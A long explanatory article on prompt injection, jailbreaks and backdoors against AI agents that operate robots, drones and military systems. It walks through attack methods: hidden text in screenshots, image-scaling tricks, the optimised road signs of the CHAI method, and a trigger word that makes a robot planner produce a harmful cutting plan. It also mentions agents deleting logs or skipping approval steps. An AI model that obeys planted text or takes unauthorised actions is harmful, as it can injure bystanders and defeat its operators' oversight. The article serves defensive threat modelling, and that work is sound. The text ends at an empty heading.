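# Prompt injection and unauthorised actions by AI agents connected to military and physical systems

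## Prompt injection, agents and the machines they operate

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. If the model only answers questions, the damage is usually a bad answer or a leaked secret. But developers also connect language models to robots, drones, industrial controllers and military planning systems, where the attacker's text can cause a physical action that nobody authorised.

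An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. An *effector* is anything those tools can operate that changes the physical world, such as a motor, valve, gate, vehicle or weapon. A planning system that only drafts recommendations for an officer has no effector, but it can still cause harm if someone acts on a bad recommendation.

### The agent loop

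Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A delivery robot with a language model as its planner can run on the same loop, with driving commands in place of file commands:

1. The developer supplies a *system prompt*, the standing instructions for the job, together with a list of the tools available.
2. The user's request joins it. In Codex the whole prompt is a list of items, and each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.
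3. Software turns the list into *tokens*, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model takes these in and produces new ones.
4. The new tokens form either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "drive to Room 101". The model itself moves nothing. Ordinary software reads the tool call and carries it out.
5. That software appends the result (a file, a camera reading, an error message) to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a final message instead of another tool call.

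Each new prompt contains the entire previous prompt. Text planted in a web page that the agent opened at its third step is therefore still in the prompt at its thirtieth, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, but whatever produces that version also processes the planted text.

Bolin also mentions that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so anyone who connects a pump controller through such a server can't rely on the sandbox to restrict what the agent does to the pump.

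### One stream of tokens

The roles in step 2 work more like punctuation than a security boundary. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used model library, explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. A template combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies into that one sequence, often with special control tokens to show where each speaker begins. These markers are conventions that each model learned in training, and two models tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, use different ones.

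A web page enters this sequence as a tool result. Text in a photograph, such as a sign on a wall, may first go through optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the lettering to characters that then become tokens. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together, skips OCR and converts the image directly into entries in the same sequence. Either way, when the model computes its next token, the operator's order, the web page and the sign differ only in their content and in the markers around them.

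Programmers have mostly eliminated a similar problem in other software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls the flaw in language models similar because the model does not receive data and instructions through separate channels. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against taking comfort from the similarity. A database engine treats commands and data as different things, so a programmer can use a parameterised query, which guarantees that the engine never runs the user's input as a command. A language model makes no such distinction, and there is "only ever 'next token'". The two accounts are compatible, since the flaws can be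 similar even though only the database flaw has a known cure.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how four open models process role markers. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier (a *probe*) to recognise the trace each marker leaves in a model's internal activations. They then wrapped real user messages in the marker for tool output, which is the situation an injected command creates. The probe gave the text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's and never more than 20 per cent of being tool output, which shows that how the text sounded had more influence than its marker.

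Attacks on agents also succeeded more often when the misreading was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it registered most strongly. Only the framing around the command varied. This is good evidence for a mechanism, though the four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters and the probes have not yet been used on larger ones.

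The newest commercial models are much more resistant to prompt injection. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison, who has followed these attacks since 2022, reported on a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios all failed against three recent Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent. In a public challenge two months earlier, 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on an older Claude model. The claim that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data now means that their resistance is not guaranteed, rather than that attacks usually work. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent, and these attempts were not independent because they were built from 72 scenarios. A determined attacker is also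 not limited to the attacks the testers tried. Neither test involved a machine with an effector.

### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that compete with the developer's system prompt. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to interact with the agent and instead puts instructions in something it will read while working for somebody else. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker has access to the model's input or controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model will take in at runtime.

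Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that a model's attacker was the person prompting it. Greshake and colleagues showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. They listed emails and code repositories as other routes, and built an early example of a prompt inside an image. Later experiments placed such prompts on physical signs. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

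They also observed that an attacker may be able to state a goal and let the model work out the steps, rather than script the attack. Attacking a machine this way takes much less technical knowledge, because someone who has never seen a robot's command set can name a destination and leave the planner to find the commands.

In one of their cases, an attacker's website adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes the result into a chatbot. The case is hard to classify because the added text arrives as part of the user's own message, although the attacker wrote it. A system that trusts everything its operator submits cannot defend against this, and people who operate machines also paste text from manuals and emails.

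### Jailbreaks, backdoors and ordinary exploits

A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, for example by giving advice that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) objected to calling this prompt injection. By his definition, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own safety filters. An attack can be both, since planted text may contain a jailbreak.

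Several of the best-known attacks that *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) reviews, including RoboPAIR and BadRobot, are jailbreaks, in which someone gets a robot to accept a harmful command. Training the model to refuse harmful commands is a sensible defence against jailbreaks. It does much less against planted instructions to do something ordinary, such as deliver an item to the room next door, because the model has no rule against such deliveries.

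An attacker plants a *backdoor* earlier, during training. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University built one for household robots in *MuTRAP* (2025). They attacked the *soft prompt*, a small set of trained numbers that each robot sends with its requests to adapt a general language model to its job. They did not change the model itself, which runs on a server. The attacker either supplies the soft prompt's training examples or has access to where it is trained, and pairs certain nonsense words with a harmful plan, typically in a tenth of the data. Across seven fairly small models, one of these trigger words produced the full harmful plan in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, while accuracy on requests without a trigger stayed above 99 per cent. The team then ran the planner on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. When a request to serve an apple included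 one trigger word, the planner produced a plan that ended with cutting the hand.

The trigger has no meaning, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't detect it. Unlike prompt injection, this attack requires access to training, so whoever secures such a robot needs to check its supply chain, specifically who trained the soft prompt and on what data.

Agents are also exposed to ordinary software exploits, which abuse mistakes in code that a programmer can usually patch. These are easy to mistake for prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that, by his account, worked 80 per cent of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and then ran code that quietly loaded a malicious file from it. Willison first classed this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it was something else, because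 the model had never obeyed an instruction from the attacker's site and even a perfect defence against injected instructions would not have stopped the attack.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for the underlying pattern, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Hardy (1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own system directory to record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

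The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability the user supplied, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply one for that file.

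An agent with effectors is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the operator's authority over doors and motors but also reads text from strangers, and its tool calls look the same whether the operator or a stranger prompted them. Lynch and Harang (2025), who work on AI security at NVIDIA, reduce the attacks they study in *From Prompts to Pwns* to one pattern: untrusted input enters a system, a component that can be manipulated processes it, and the result goes to a tool. Their diagram includes robotic control among the destinations.

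Hardy could redesign the compiler so that each write used the right authority, but a developer has no dependable way to do the same inside a language model. For this reason, David C calls the model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That may be tolerable for a chatbot with a search function. If the agent can open a sluice gate, the worst case is that an attacker operates the gate, unless software outside the model checks authorisation before the gate moves.

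### Authentication, authorisation and safety

*Authentication* establishes who is asking. *Authorisation* establishes whether that person may have this action carried out. *Safety* concerns whether the action causes harm. People often confuse the three, but a system can pass one check and fail another.

Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot that an operator authorises to carry a medicine package from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as an update and changes the route. Because the new route involves no collision or speeding, a physical safety check would not flag it, even though nobody with the authority to change the destination has done so.

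Their notation keeps the properties apart. A safety policy S(s, a) equals 1 when action a is safe in state s of the robot and its surroundings. A separate set, Π_M(s, t), contains the actions that mission M authorises in state s at time t, and an action is authorised only if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t).

Neither definition refers to the other. The second includes time because permission can lapse. Driving to Station 101 is authorised at 14:00 but not at 15:00, although the corridor is just as safe. Authorisation also doesn't depend on whether the notice is true. If Station 101 really has closed, someone entitled to redirect the package should do so.

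A digital signature authenticates an order by showing that the holder of a key approved it and that nobody altered it afterwards, but it does not show that the order was wise or narrow enough. If the operator signs an order to take any package to any station, a mistaken trip to Station 103 is still authenticated and authorised. In a familiar kind of industrial accident, a properly identified operator gives an order they are entitled to give, and it hurts someone.

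### When the tool moves matter

Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used a prompt injection in an email invitation to turn on a household boiler. The injection works the same way whether the tool call edits a file or opens a valve, but the options for dealing with the result are different.

Unlike many software mistakes, a spilled tank or a broken arm cannot be undone from a backup (Hardy's billing file shows that some software mistakes can't be either). Willison was impressed by the 6,000 failed emails but still would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That risk is most common in systems with effectors.

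Another safeguard, monitoring for failed tool calls, can be lost when machines act quickly. David C recommends it because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. The advice is sound when the early attempts fail visibly and someone has time to respond. But a vehicle or robot arm can do harm within a second of the first successful call, and the log is then useful only for investigating what happened.

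A hijacked forklift can also injure bystanders who have never heard of the agent, whereas a hijacked email assistant mostly harms its user and the user's contacts. Stopping the machine when in doubt is not always safe. A drone in flight cannot simply stop, and Chepuri and Srivastava count feeding a robot false warnings to keep it still as an attack in itself.

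## Drawing up the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they could get in and what they could make it do. For an agent with effectors, it has to answer five questions about one particular deployment:

1. What can the agent move, and with which credentials?
2. What does it read, and who could have written it?
3. Where does untrusted content cross into a part of the system that trusts it?
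4. What does the attacker know, and what can they do?
5. What is the worst action each input could lead to?

Published catalogues of attacks are useful for checking a threat model for omissions, but they are a poor starting point. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend two such catalogues, OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, but warn that the catalogues may miss some attacks specific to agents. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

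A hypothetical military supply depot, which already goes against that advice, has an agent at its vehicle gate. The agent reads delivery papers by OCR and searches the web to check hauliers and part numbers. It can request approval from the duty officer, open the gate and launch a patrol drone. Its system prompt includes an instruction to get approval before opening the gate or launching the drone.

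### Effectors and credentials

The depot has two effectors, the gate and the drone. The threat model should list each with its credential, which is the password, key or network permission that makes the controller accept a command. The credential limits what a hijacked agent can do, so if the gate account also opens the ammunition store, the store belongs on the list even though nobody meant the agent to use it.

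The agencies describe a similar mistake in an office. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all that access. The audit log looks normal because every action comes from a trusted account.

Some effectors are indirect, because another system acts on files the agent can change. In March 2026 Willison described an attack on the coding tool Cline, whose developers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. The agent had no access to the keys for publishing releases, but it shared a cache with the job that did. Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could reach the keys through the cache by injecting instructions into a bug report, and an anonymous attacker later published an unauthorised release. The depot would have the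 same problem if its agent could edit a patrol schedule that the drone's software reads overnight.

### Inputs and their possible writers

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) counts any channel that supplies data to the model as a possible attack route, including microphones and laser range-finders. Lynch and Harang list several more that a developer could easily forget: the descriptions of the agent's tools, its working notes, its memory of past sessions, and messages from other agents.

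The threat model lists everyone who could write to each input, which is usually more people than normally do. For example, a delivery note may pass from a supplier's clerk to a haulier to a driver before it reaches the scanner, and any of them could add a line.

An agent's memory needs particular care because planted text saved there can take effect again whenever the software retrieves it, long after the attacker has gone. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) make this point in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, a threat analysis of a robot that uses a language model as its planner. Under Lynch and Harang's rule, "once tainted, always untrusted", the agent's summary of a web page deserves no more trust than the page. Anyone who could have written something the agent has read is therefore a possible writer of its memory.

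Several machines may also share one prompt. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examines a system in which a single model call takes in what every robot observes and returns one action for each. Text that one robot's camera picks up can then change what any other robot does.

### Where untrusted data crosses over

The next step is a data-flow diagram, which shows every component, an arrow for each flow of data, and a line (a *trust boundary*) around the parts the operator controls. Attacks enter where an arrow crosses a trust boundary. Nagaraja and colleagues drew a diagram of this kind for a ground robot whose planning software runs on a nearby server and queries a language model in the cloud. They put one boundary around the server and another around the robot. Data crosses these boundaries at six points: the user interface, the link to the cloud model, an external camera, outside services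 such as web search, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings.

They then traced three routes from an attacker to a moving robot. In one, a user types the malicious instruction, and in another a camera picks it up from the scene. In the third, which is easier to overlook, the model reads it on a web page during a search. When the model provider runs these searches on its own servers, the operator's software never receives the page and has no record that the model consulted it. The depot's engineers therefore need to find out where the search tool runs, because the results may never pass through a web filter on their own network.

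The model's reply also crosses a boundary on its way back, and Nagaraja and colleagues treat it as untrusted however reliable the model is thought to be. In the architecture they modelled, they found that nothing between the user interface and the robot independently checked whether a plan was safe. They have not yet tested the analysis on a physical robot, so it helps identify where a check may be missing but does not measure how often real robots lack one.

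### What the attacker knows and can do

Nagaraja and colleagues consider attackers who can alter network traffic, compromise an outside service, manipulate what a camera sees, type instructions as a user, or fit hardware inside the robot. They also treat the cloud model itself as untrusted. They exclude attackers who poisoned the model's training, already have privileged access, or have the capabilities of a state. These limits keep an academic analysis manageable, but a military depot can't exclude state attackers, since a hostile state is probably the attacker it has most reason to worry about.

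The depot should also assume that the attacker knows the agent's tools and system prompt, because crafted input can make a model disclose both. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker who knows neither may still succeed by stating a goal and letting the model work out the steps.

The threat model also includes insiders, because users may ask an agent to do things they have no authority to do themselves. In another of the agencies' scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

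The attacker's action may be added to the agent's proper task or replace it, and *When Prompts Control Robots* covers both cases. An added action is harder to notice. For example, the depot agent might admit the expected lorry and then leave the gate open.

Some attackers can bypass the model altogether. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose model issues a command to stop, which an attacker on the network replaces with a command to continue. Resistance to prompt injection would not prevent this, so the links to the gate and the drone also belong in the threat model.

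### Three conditions for harm

Take one input *i* and one effector *e*. Injected text from *i* can cause harm through *e*, written H(i, e), only if three conditions hold:

- U(i): untrusted content from *i* reaches the model.
- E(e): the model can trigger *e*.
- N(i, e): no independent check stands between them.

In symbols,

H(i, e) ⇒ U(i) ∧ E(e) ∧ N(i, e).

U, E and N are necessary for a successful attack but don't guarantee one, because the model may ignore the text. The attack tree from Nagaraja and colleagues describes a successful attack more fully by including the model's response. The attacker must get an instruction in, the model must turn it into an unsafe plan, and the software must fail to catch the plan. U, E and N are more useful to a designer because they can be established by inspecting the system, whereas the model's resistance is a probability that depends on how hard someone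 tries. If any of the three is false, an attack cannot succeed by this path, however persuasive the text. In a system that only gives advice, the person who carries out the advice takes the place of the effector.

The third condition takes the most judgement, because many checks are less independent than they look. The system in *When Prompts Control Robots* has a module called the Verifier, which decides whether a task is complete. But the Verifier is a language model that reads the same shared prompt as the planner, so an injection can reach both. For reliable measurements, the experiments used a separate Checker, which had no language model and read the simulation's true state directly. A real machine needs a similar check before commands reach its motors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, similarly recommends limits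 on tools and actions that sit outside the agent's reasoning, where text in the prompt cannot override them.

The agencies also warn against software that checks permissions only once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result. An attacker who arrives later can use permissions that nobody has rechecked.

A check also has to test the right property. An obstacle sensor on the depot gate is independent of the model, but it checks only whether the gate can move safely, not whether the movement was authorised.

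### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb resemble these conditions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting its user's secrets and sending them out. Vendors have usually responded to such attacks by closing the outgoing channel.

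Closing that channel would not protect the depot's gate. Even with no confidential files and no way to send a message out, the agent could still open the gate because of a line on a delivery note. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026, has the same gap. It restricts outgoing requests so that an injection cannot send data to an attacker, but OpenAI warns on its help page, which Willison quotes, that an injection could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. Willison (2025) wrote in *Prompt injection*, his series of posts on the subject, that the trifecta covers only data theft and that other risks are "even nastier".

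He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) because it goes further. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

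Opening a gate changes state, so the rule extends to machines. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", but Willison soon objected that an agent could do harm with those two alone. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include any system that matters, and that an agent without B would be, for example, one in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

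If Ayzenberg's reading is right, the rule becomes simpler for machines. A gate that matters is a sensitive system (B), and opening it changes state (C), so any agent that can open the gate already has both properties and can give up only A. An agent with a consequential effector must therefore either read nothing untrusted or have a reliable check on what it does, which brings the rule close to the three conditions. Someone who reads B as "private data" will reach the more dangerous conclusion that a forklift with no access to private data is lower risk.

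Some software can give up A, untrusted input. Meta's example is an internal coding agent that accepts material only from known authors. A camera facing a public road can't restrict its input this way, and delivery papers come from outsiders, so the check is the only option left for most machines.

Tim Kellogg's *MCP Colors*, which Willison summarised in November 2025, fits physical systems better. Kellogg marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, and tries to keep red and blue tools apart. He labelled about 200 tools with help from a language model. The depot's drone would be both red and blue, because launching it is a critical action and its camera sends back whatever is in view, which could include untrusted instructions.

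Meta's rule also has gaps that matter little for data theft but more for machines. The rule applies within a session, meaning one run with a fresh prompt, but a gate that the agent opened in the morning session may still be open in the afternoon one. Meta also allows an agent to browse the web first and gain access to internal systems later, provided it disables communication. An agent controlling a machine would need its effectors disabled too, because the web text is still in its prompt. Strictly, C covers effectors, but Meta's example mentions only communication. An attacker who wants the gate to stay shut only needs the agent to do nothing, which doesn't change any state.

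### Four kinds of outcome

The possible results fall into four groups, here in rough order from worst to least bad, with examples from the invented depot.

| Outcome | Depot example | Can anyone undo it? | Time before harm | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | Drone flies into people unloading a lorry | No, if it injures someone | Seconds | Those nearby |
| False recommendation that a person acts on | Agent reports that mislabelled medical supplies are correct, and the officer accepts them | Only until someone uses them | Hours or days | Every unit the depot supplies |
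| Physically safe but unauthorised action | Gate opens normally for the wrong lorry | The gate can close, but stolen stock may be gone | Minutes | People on the site |
| Stopped or delayed machine | Gate stays shut to a genuine delivery | Usually, by hand | Minutes to days | Those waiting for supplies |

This ranking puts reversibility first, then speed, then the number of people exposed, but that order is a judgement. Putting the number of people first would move the false recommendation to the top, which is probably right for a military planning system whose advice affects thousands.

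The agencies' criteria are impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to apply to an attacker. An engineer can use past failures to estimate how often a worn gate motor will fail, but an attacker looks for the weakest path and may use it only once, when it matters. Likelihood is more useful for deciding which of two equally bad paths to fix first.

False recommendations get the least attention in advice written for ordinary software. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a "lower consequence" outcome, and Lynch and Harang suggest accepting the risk and reducing it with citations and user education. That is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but a planning system's main purpose is to produce recommendations, and a false one can lead to any of the other three outcomes if an officer acts on it.

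The bottom of the ranking has exceptions as well, since a gate that stays shut in front of a fire engine can cost lives.

### The depot agent's inputs and checks

The invented depot's threat model fits in one table.

| Input | Possible writers | Worst likely action | Existing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer's typed requests | The officer, anyone at an unlocked terminal, the author of any text the officer pastes in | Gate opens or drone launches for someone with no authority | Login |
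| Delivery papers, read by OCR | Supplier, haulier, driver, anyone else who handles the papers | Gate opens for an unauthorised lorry | System prompt tells the agent to request approval; obstacle sensor on the gate |
| Web search results | Anyone who can publish or alter a page | Gate opens, or drone flies to the far side of the site as a diversion | System prompt; a web filter, if the search runs on the depot's network |
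| Replies to approval requests | The officer, anyone with access to the message channel | Gate opens on a forged approval | Login to the message channel |
| Drone camera and status reports | Anyone who can put text in view or interfere with the radio link | Drone abandons its patrol, or gate opens | Flight computer keeps the drone inside the perimeter |
| Notes from earlier shifts | Anyone whose text the agent has read before | Any of the above, days later | None |
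| Tool descriptions | The firms that supply the tools | Any of the above | Purchasing checks |

The third column gives the action that an attacker at each input would probably want most, but every input can reach both effectors, because all the text enters one prompt and one agent holds both credentials. Tracing each route separately would not rule out any of these combinations. Lynch and Harang point out that the number of possible paths through an agent grows exponentially once it works in a loop.

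All three conditions hold between the delivery papers and the gate. The papers reach the model, and the model can open the gate. The model may fail to follow its system prompt, and the obstacle sensor does not control who may enter. The agent decides whether to ask for approval, and the gate controller accepts the command either way, so approval is not an independent check. An agent can start skipping such a step without anyone telling it to. The agencies therefore advise that designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Even when the agent does ask, the officer may see only its summary of the papers, so a false summary can lead the officer to approve the request.

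The drone's flight computer is an independent check on flights beyond the perimeter, but it would not stop a diversion inside the perimeter.

The most valuable change would be a gate controller that refuses any command without valid authorisation, which signed missions and provenance labels can help establish. The agencies also suggest splitting an agent's work into separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the depot, one component could read the papers and pass on only an eight-digit order number, while another, with no access to the papers or the web, operates the gate. This format would block a written instruction but not a false order number, so the second component would still have to check the number against the depot's records.

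A table with one row per input can miss attacks that combine several. A delivery note containing only a web address, for example, looks harmless until the agent opens the page. For such interactions the agencies recommend STPA-Sec, a systems engineering method. It starts with the losses an operator cannot accept and works back through the commands that could cause them, including correct commands sent at the wrong time. Starting from "an unauthorised lorry gets in", the depot's engineers would trace the loss to the gate controller, and perhaps also to a guard who waves through any lorry once the gate is open.

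## Instructions hidden in images and on physical signs

The depot agent reads typed text and also the words in scanned delivery papers and the drone's camera images. An attacker can add a line to the papers, or put up a printed notice where the drone will fly past, without logging in to anything or touching the machine.

### How words in a picture reach the model

When a system pastes OCR text into a prompt, nothing shows where the text came from unless the software labels it as scanned. A line that a driver added to a paper document may be in different handwriting and outside the printed form, but in an unlabelled prompt it looks the same as something the duty officer typed.

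Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describe this fault in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asked a question about a screenshot, Comet extracted the text from the image and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, suspected that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public.

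A vision-language model has no paste step, because the words on a sign never become characters at all. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

Here I is the image and p is the typed prompt. The vision encoder f_v converts the image and the tokenizer f_t converts the prompt into vectors in the same space. The language model f_l combines these to produce the output y.

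The model can often recognise that the words came from a sign. In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mentioned the sign in its explanation and still followed it. But the image doesn't show who put the sign up or whether they had any authority, and the output, perhaps just "proceed", has no record of the sign.

A filter on typed text checks only the prompt p, but the attacker's words are in the image I. In an OCR system, the filter could catch them if engineers also ran it on the OCR output. With a vision-language model, engineers would have to add a separate OCR program to extract text for the filter, which would still miss any lettering that the model can read but the OCR program can't.

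### Text that people overlook

In the Comet attack, the text was faint light blue on a yellow background. A person would probably miss it, but software reads pixel values and can detect very slight differences in colour. Once the user took a screenshot and asked about it, the hidden instructions could direct the browser's tools, which had access to any account the user was logged in to.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, with no mention of a fix. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity as saying it had fixed a different flaw, which Brave disclosed in August. The day after Brave published the screenshot flaw, Perplexity published a post on its defences in which it called prompt injection unsolved. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to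 audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity hired the security firm before the browser's launch, and testers extracted private information from Gmail with four injection techniques.

Another method hides text that people cannot see in the full-size picture. Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them. The software calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones, some of which count for much more than others. An attacker who knows the calculation can change the pixels that count most so that the text appears only in the small version. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the AI service Genspark. In the command-line test, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture and the agent emailed the user's calendar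 data to the attacker. The agent did not ask the user first because the default configuration of Zapier, a connected service, approved every tool call automatically.

Trail of Bits reported no fix from any vendor. It advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, to show users the exact image that the model receives, and to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. The preview would help a clerk who uploads a scan, but nobody checks every frame from a patrol drone. The attack is also less suited to drones because it needs control over individual pixels, which an attacker has in a file but not on a sign that a camera sees from a changing distance. At the depot, the scanned papers are therefore more exposed than the camera.

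Physical text can escape notice in other ways. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested smart glasses with notices in Chinese and German, which the wearer might not understand, and with fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Often an attacker won't need to hide the text, since people regularly walk past printed notices without reading them.

### CHAI

A sign's colours can affect whether an AI model follows the instruction on it. Burbano and colleagues showed a driving model a sign telling it to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, and the model correctly stopped. When they changed the colours slightly but kept the same wording, it drove on. They presented CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), their method of searching for signs that models will follow, at an IEEE conference on secure machine learning in 2026.

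Their attacker can put a sign in view but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knows the task and the system prompt, and can try signs on the same model beforehand, but does not know exactly what picture the camera will take. One sign therefore has to work on many pictures. Given sample images I₁ to Iₙ and the answer yᵢ* that the attacker wants for each, the search looks for the sign π, meaning its wording and appearance together, that maximises

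Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ*].

The function g places the sign in the image, f is the model under attack, and the bracket equals 1 when the model outputs the answer the attacker wants.

In the first stage of the search, a language model generated short phrases, received the results and generated more, up to a list of ten. An optimiser then tried combinations of phrase and colour, concentrating on whatever had scored best so far. The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the success rate was 6 per cent with optimised colours and poor wording, 26 per cent with plain colours and good wording, and 73 per cent with optimised colours and good wording.

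There were three tasks:

- *Landing.* A drone in an emergency chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded roof. The pictures came from a simulator.
- *Driving.* DriveLM, a driving system, asks a model a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. The attacker wants an unsafe one, such as driving on while people cross. The pictures came from real streets.
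- *Tracking.* CloudTrack, a drone system, finds cars and asks a model whether one matches a description, in this case a Santa Cruz police car. The attacker adds police lettering to a civilian car. These pictures were also simulated.

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a robot's own hardware. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. "New images" are pictures the search had not used.

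| Task | Model | No sign, new images | Sign, images used in the search | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 |

Other summaries give slightly different numbers. The paper's introduction has 95.5 per cent for tracking, and UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, has 68.1 per cent for landing.

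The "no sign" column shows that InternVL chose the attacker's driving action a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the sign accounted for nearly all of the effect. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over to new images better on GPT-4o because it is better at reading text. If so, a more capable vision model may also be easier to attack.

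The real-vehicle test used a small robot car with a second one parked in front of it, so the right command was to stop. The printed sign was either on the parked car or beside it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 4 per cent of the time without a sign, 88 per cent with the sign on the parked car and 93 per cent with the sign beside it. InternVL did so 17, 54 and 42 per cent of the time, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a crash, but interpreted the sign to mean that going forward was safe.

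Burbano and colleagues suggest three kinds of defence but test none: filters on the image or the model's output, training that teaches models to resist such signs, and methods with mathematical guarantees, adapted from earlier work on adversarial patches (printed patterns that confuse image recognition). They doubt that authentication would work on a public street, where a vehicle may have to obey a stranger holding a sign at roadworks. Turning off text reading would also stop the vehicle from obeying that sign. They think the agent has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its mission and surroundings.

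That objection to authentication is much weaker at a military depot, where the few people entitled to redirect a patrol drone are known in advance and don't need to use signs to do it.

### Notes beside a robot arm

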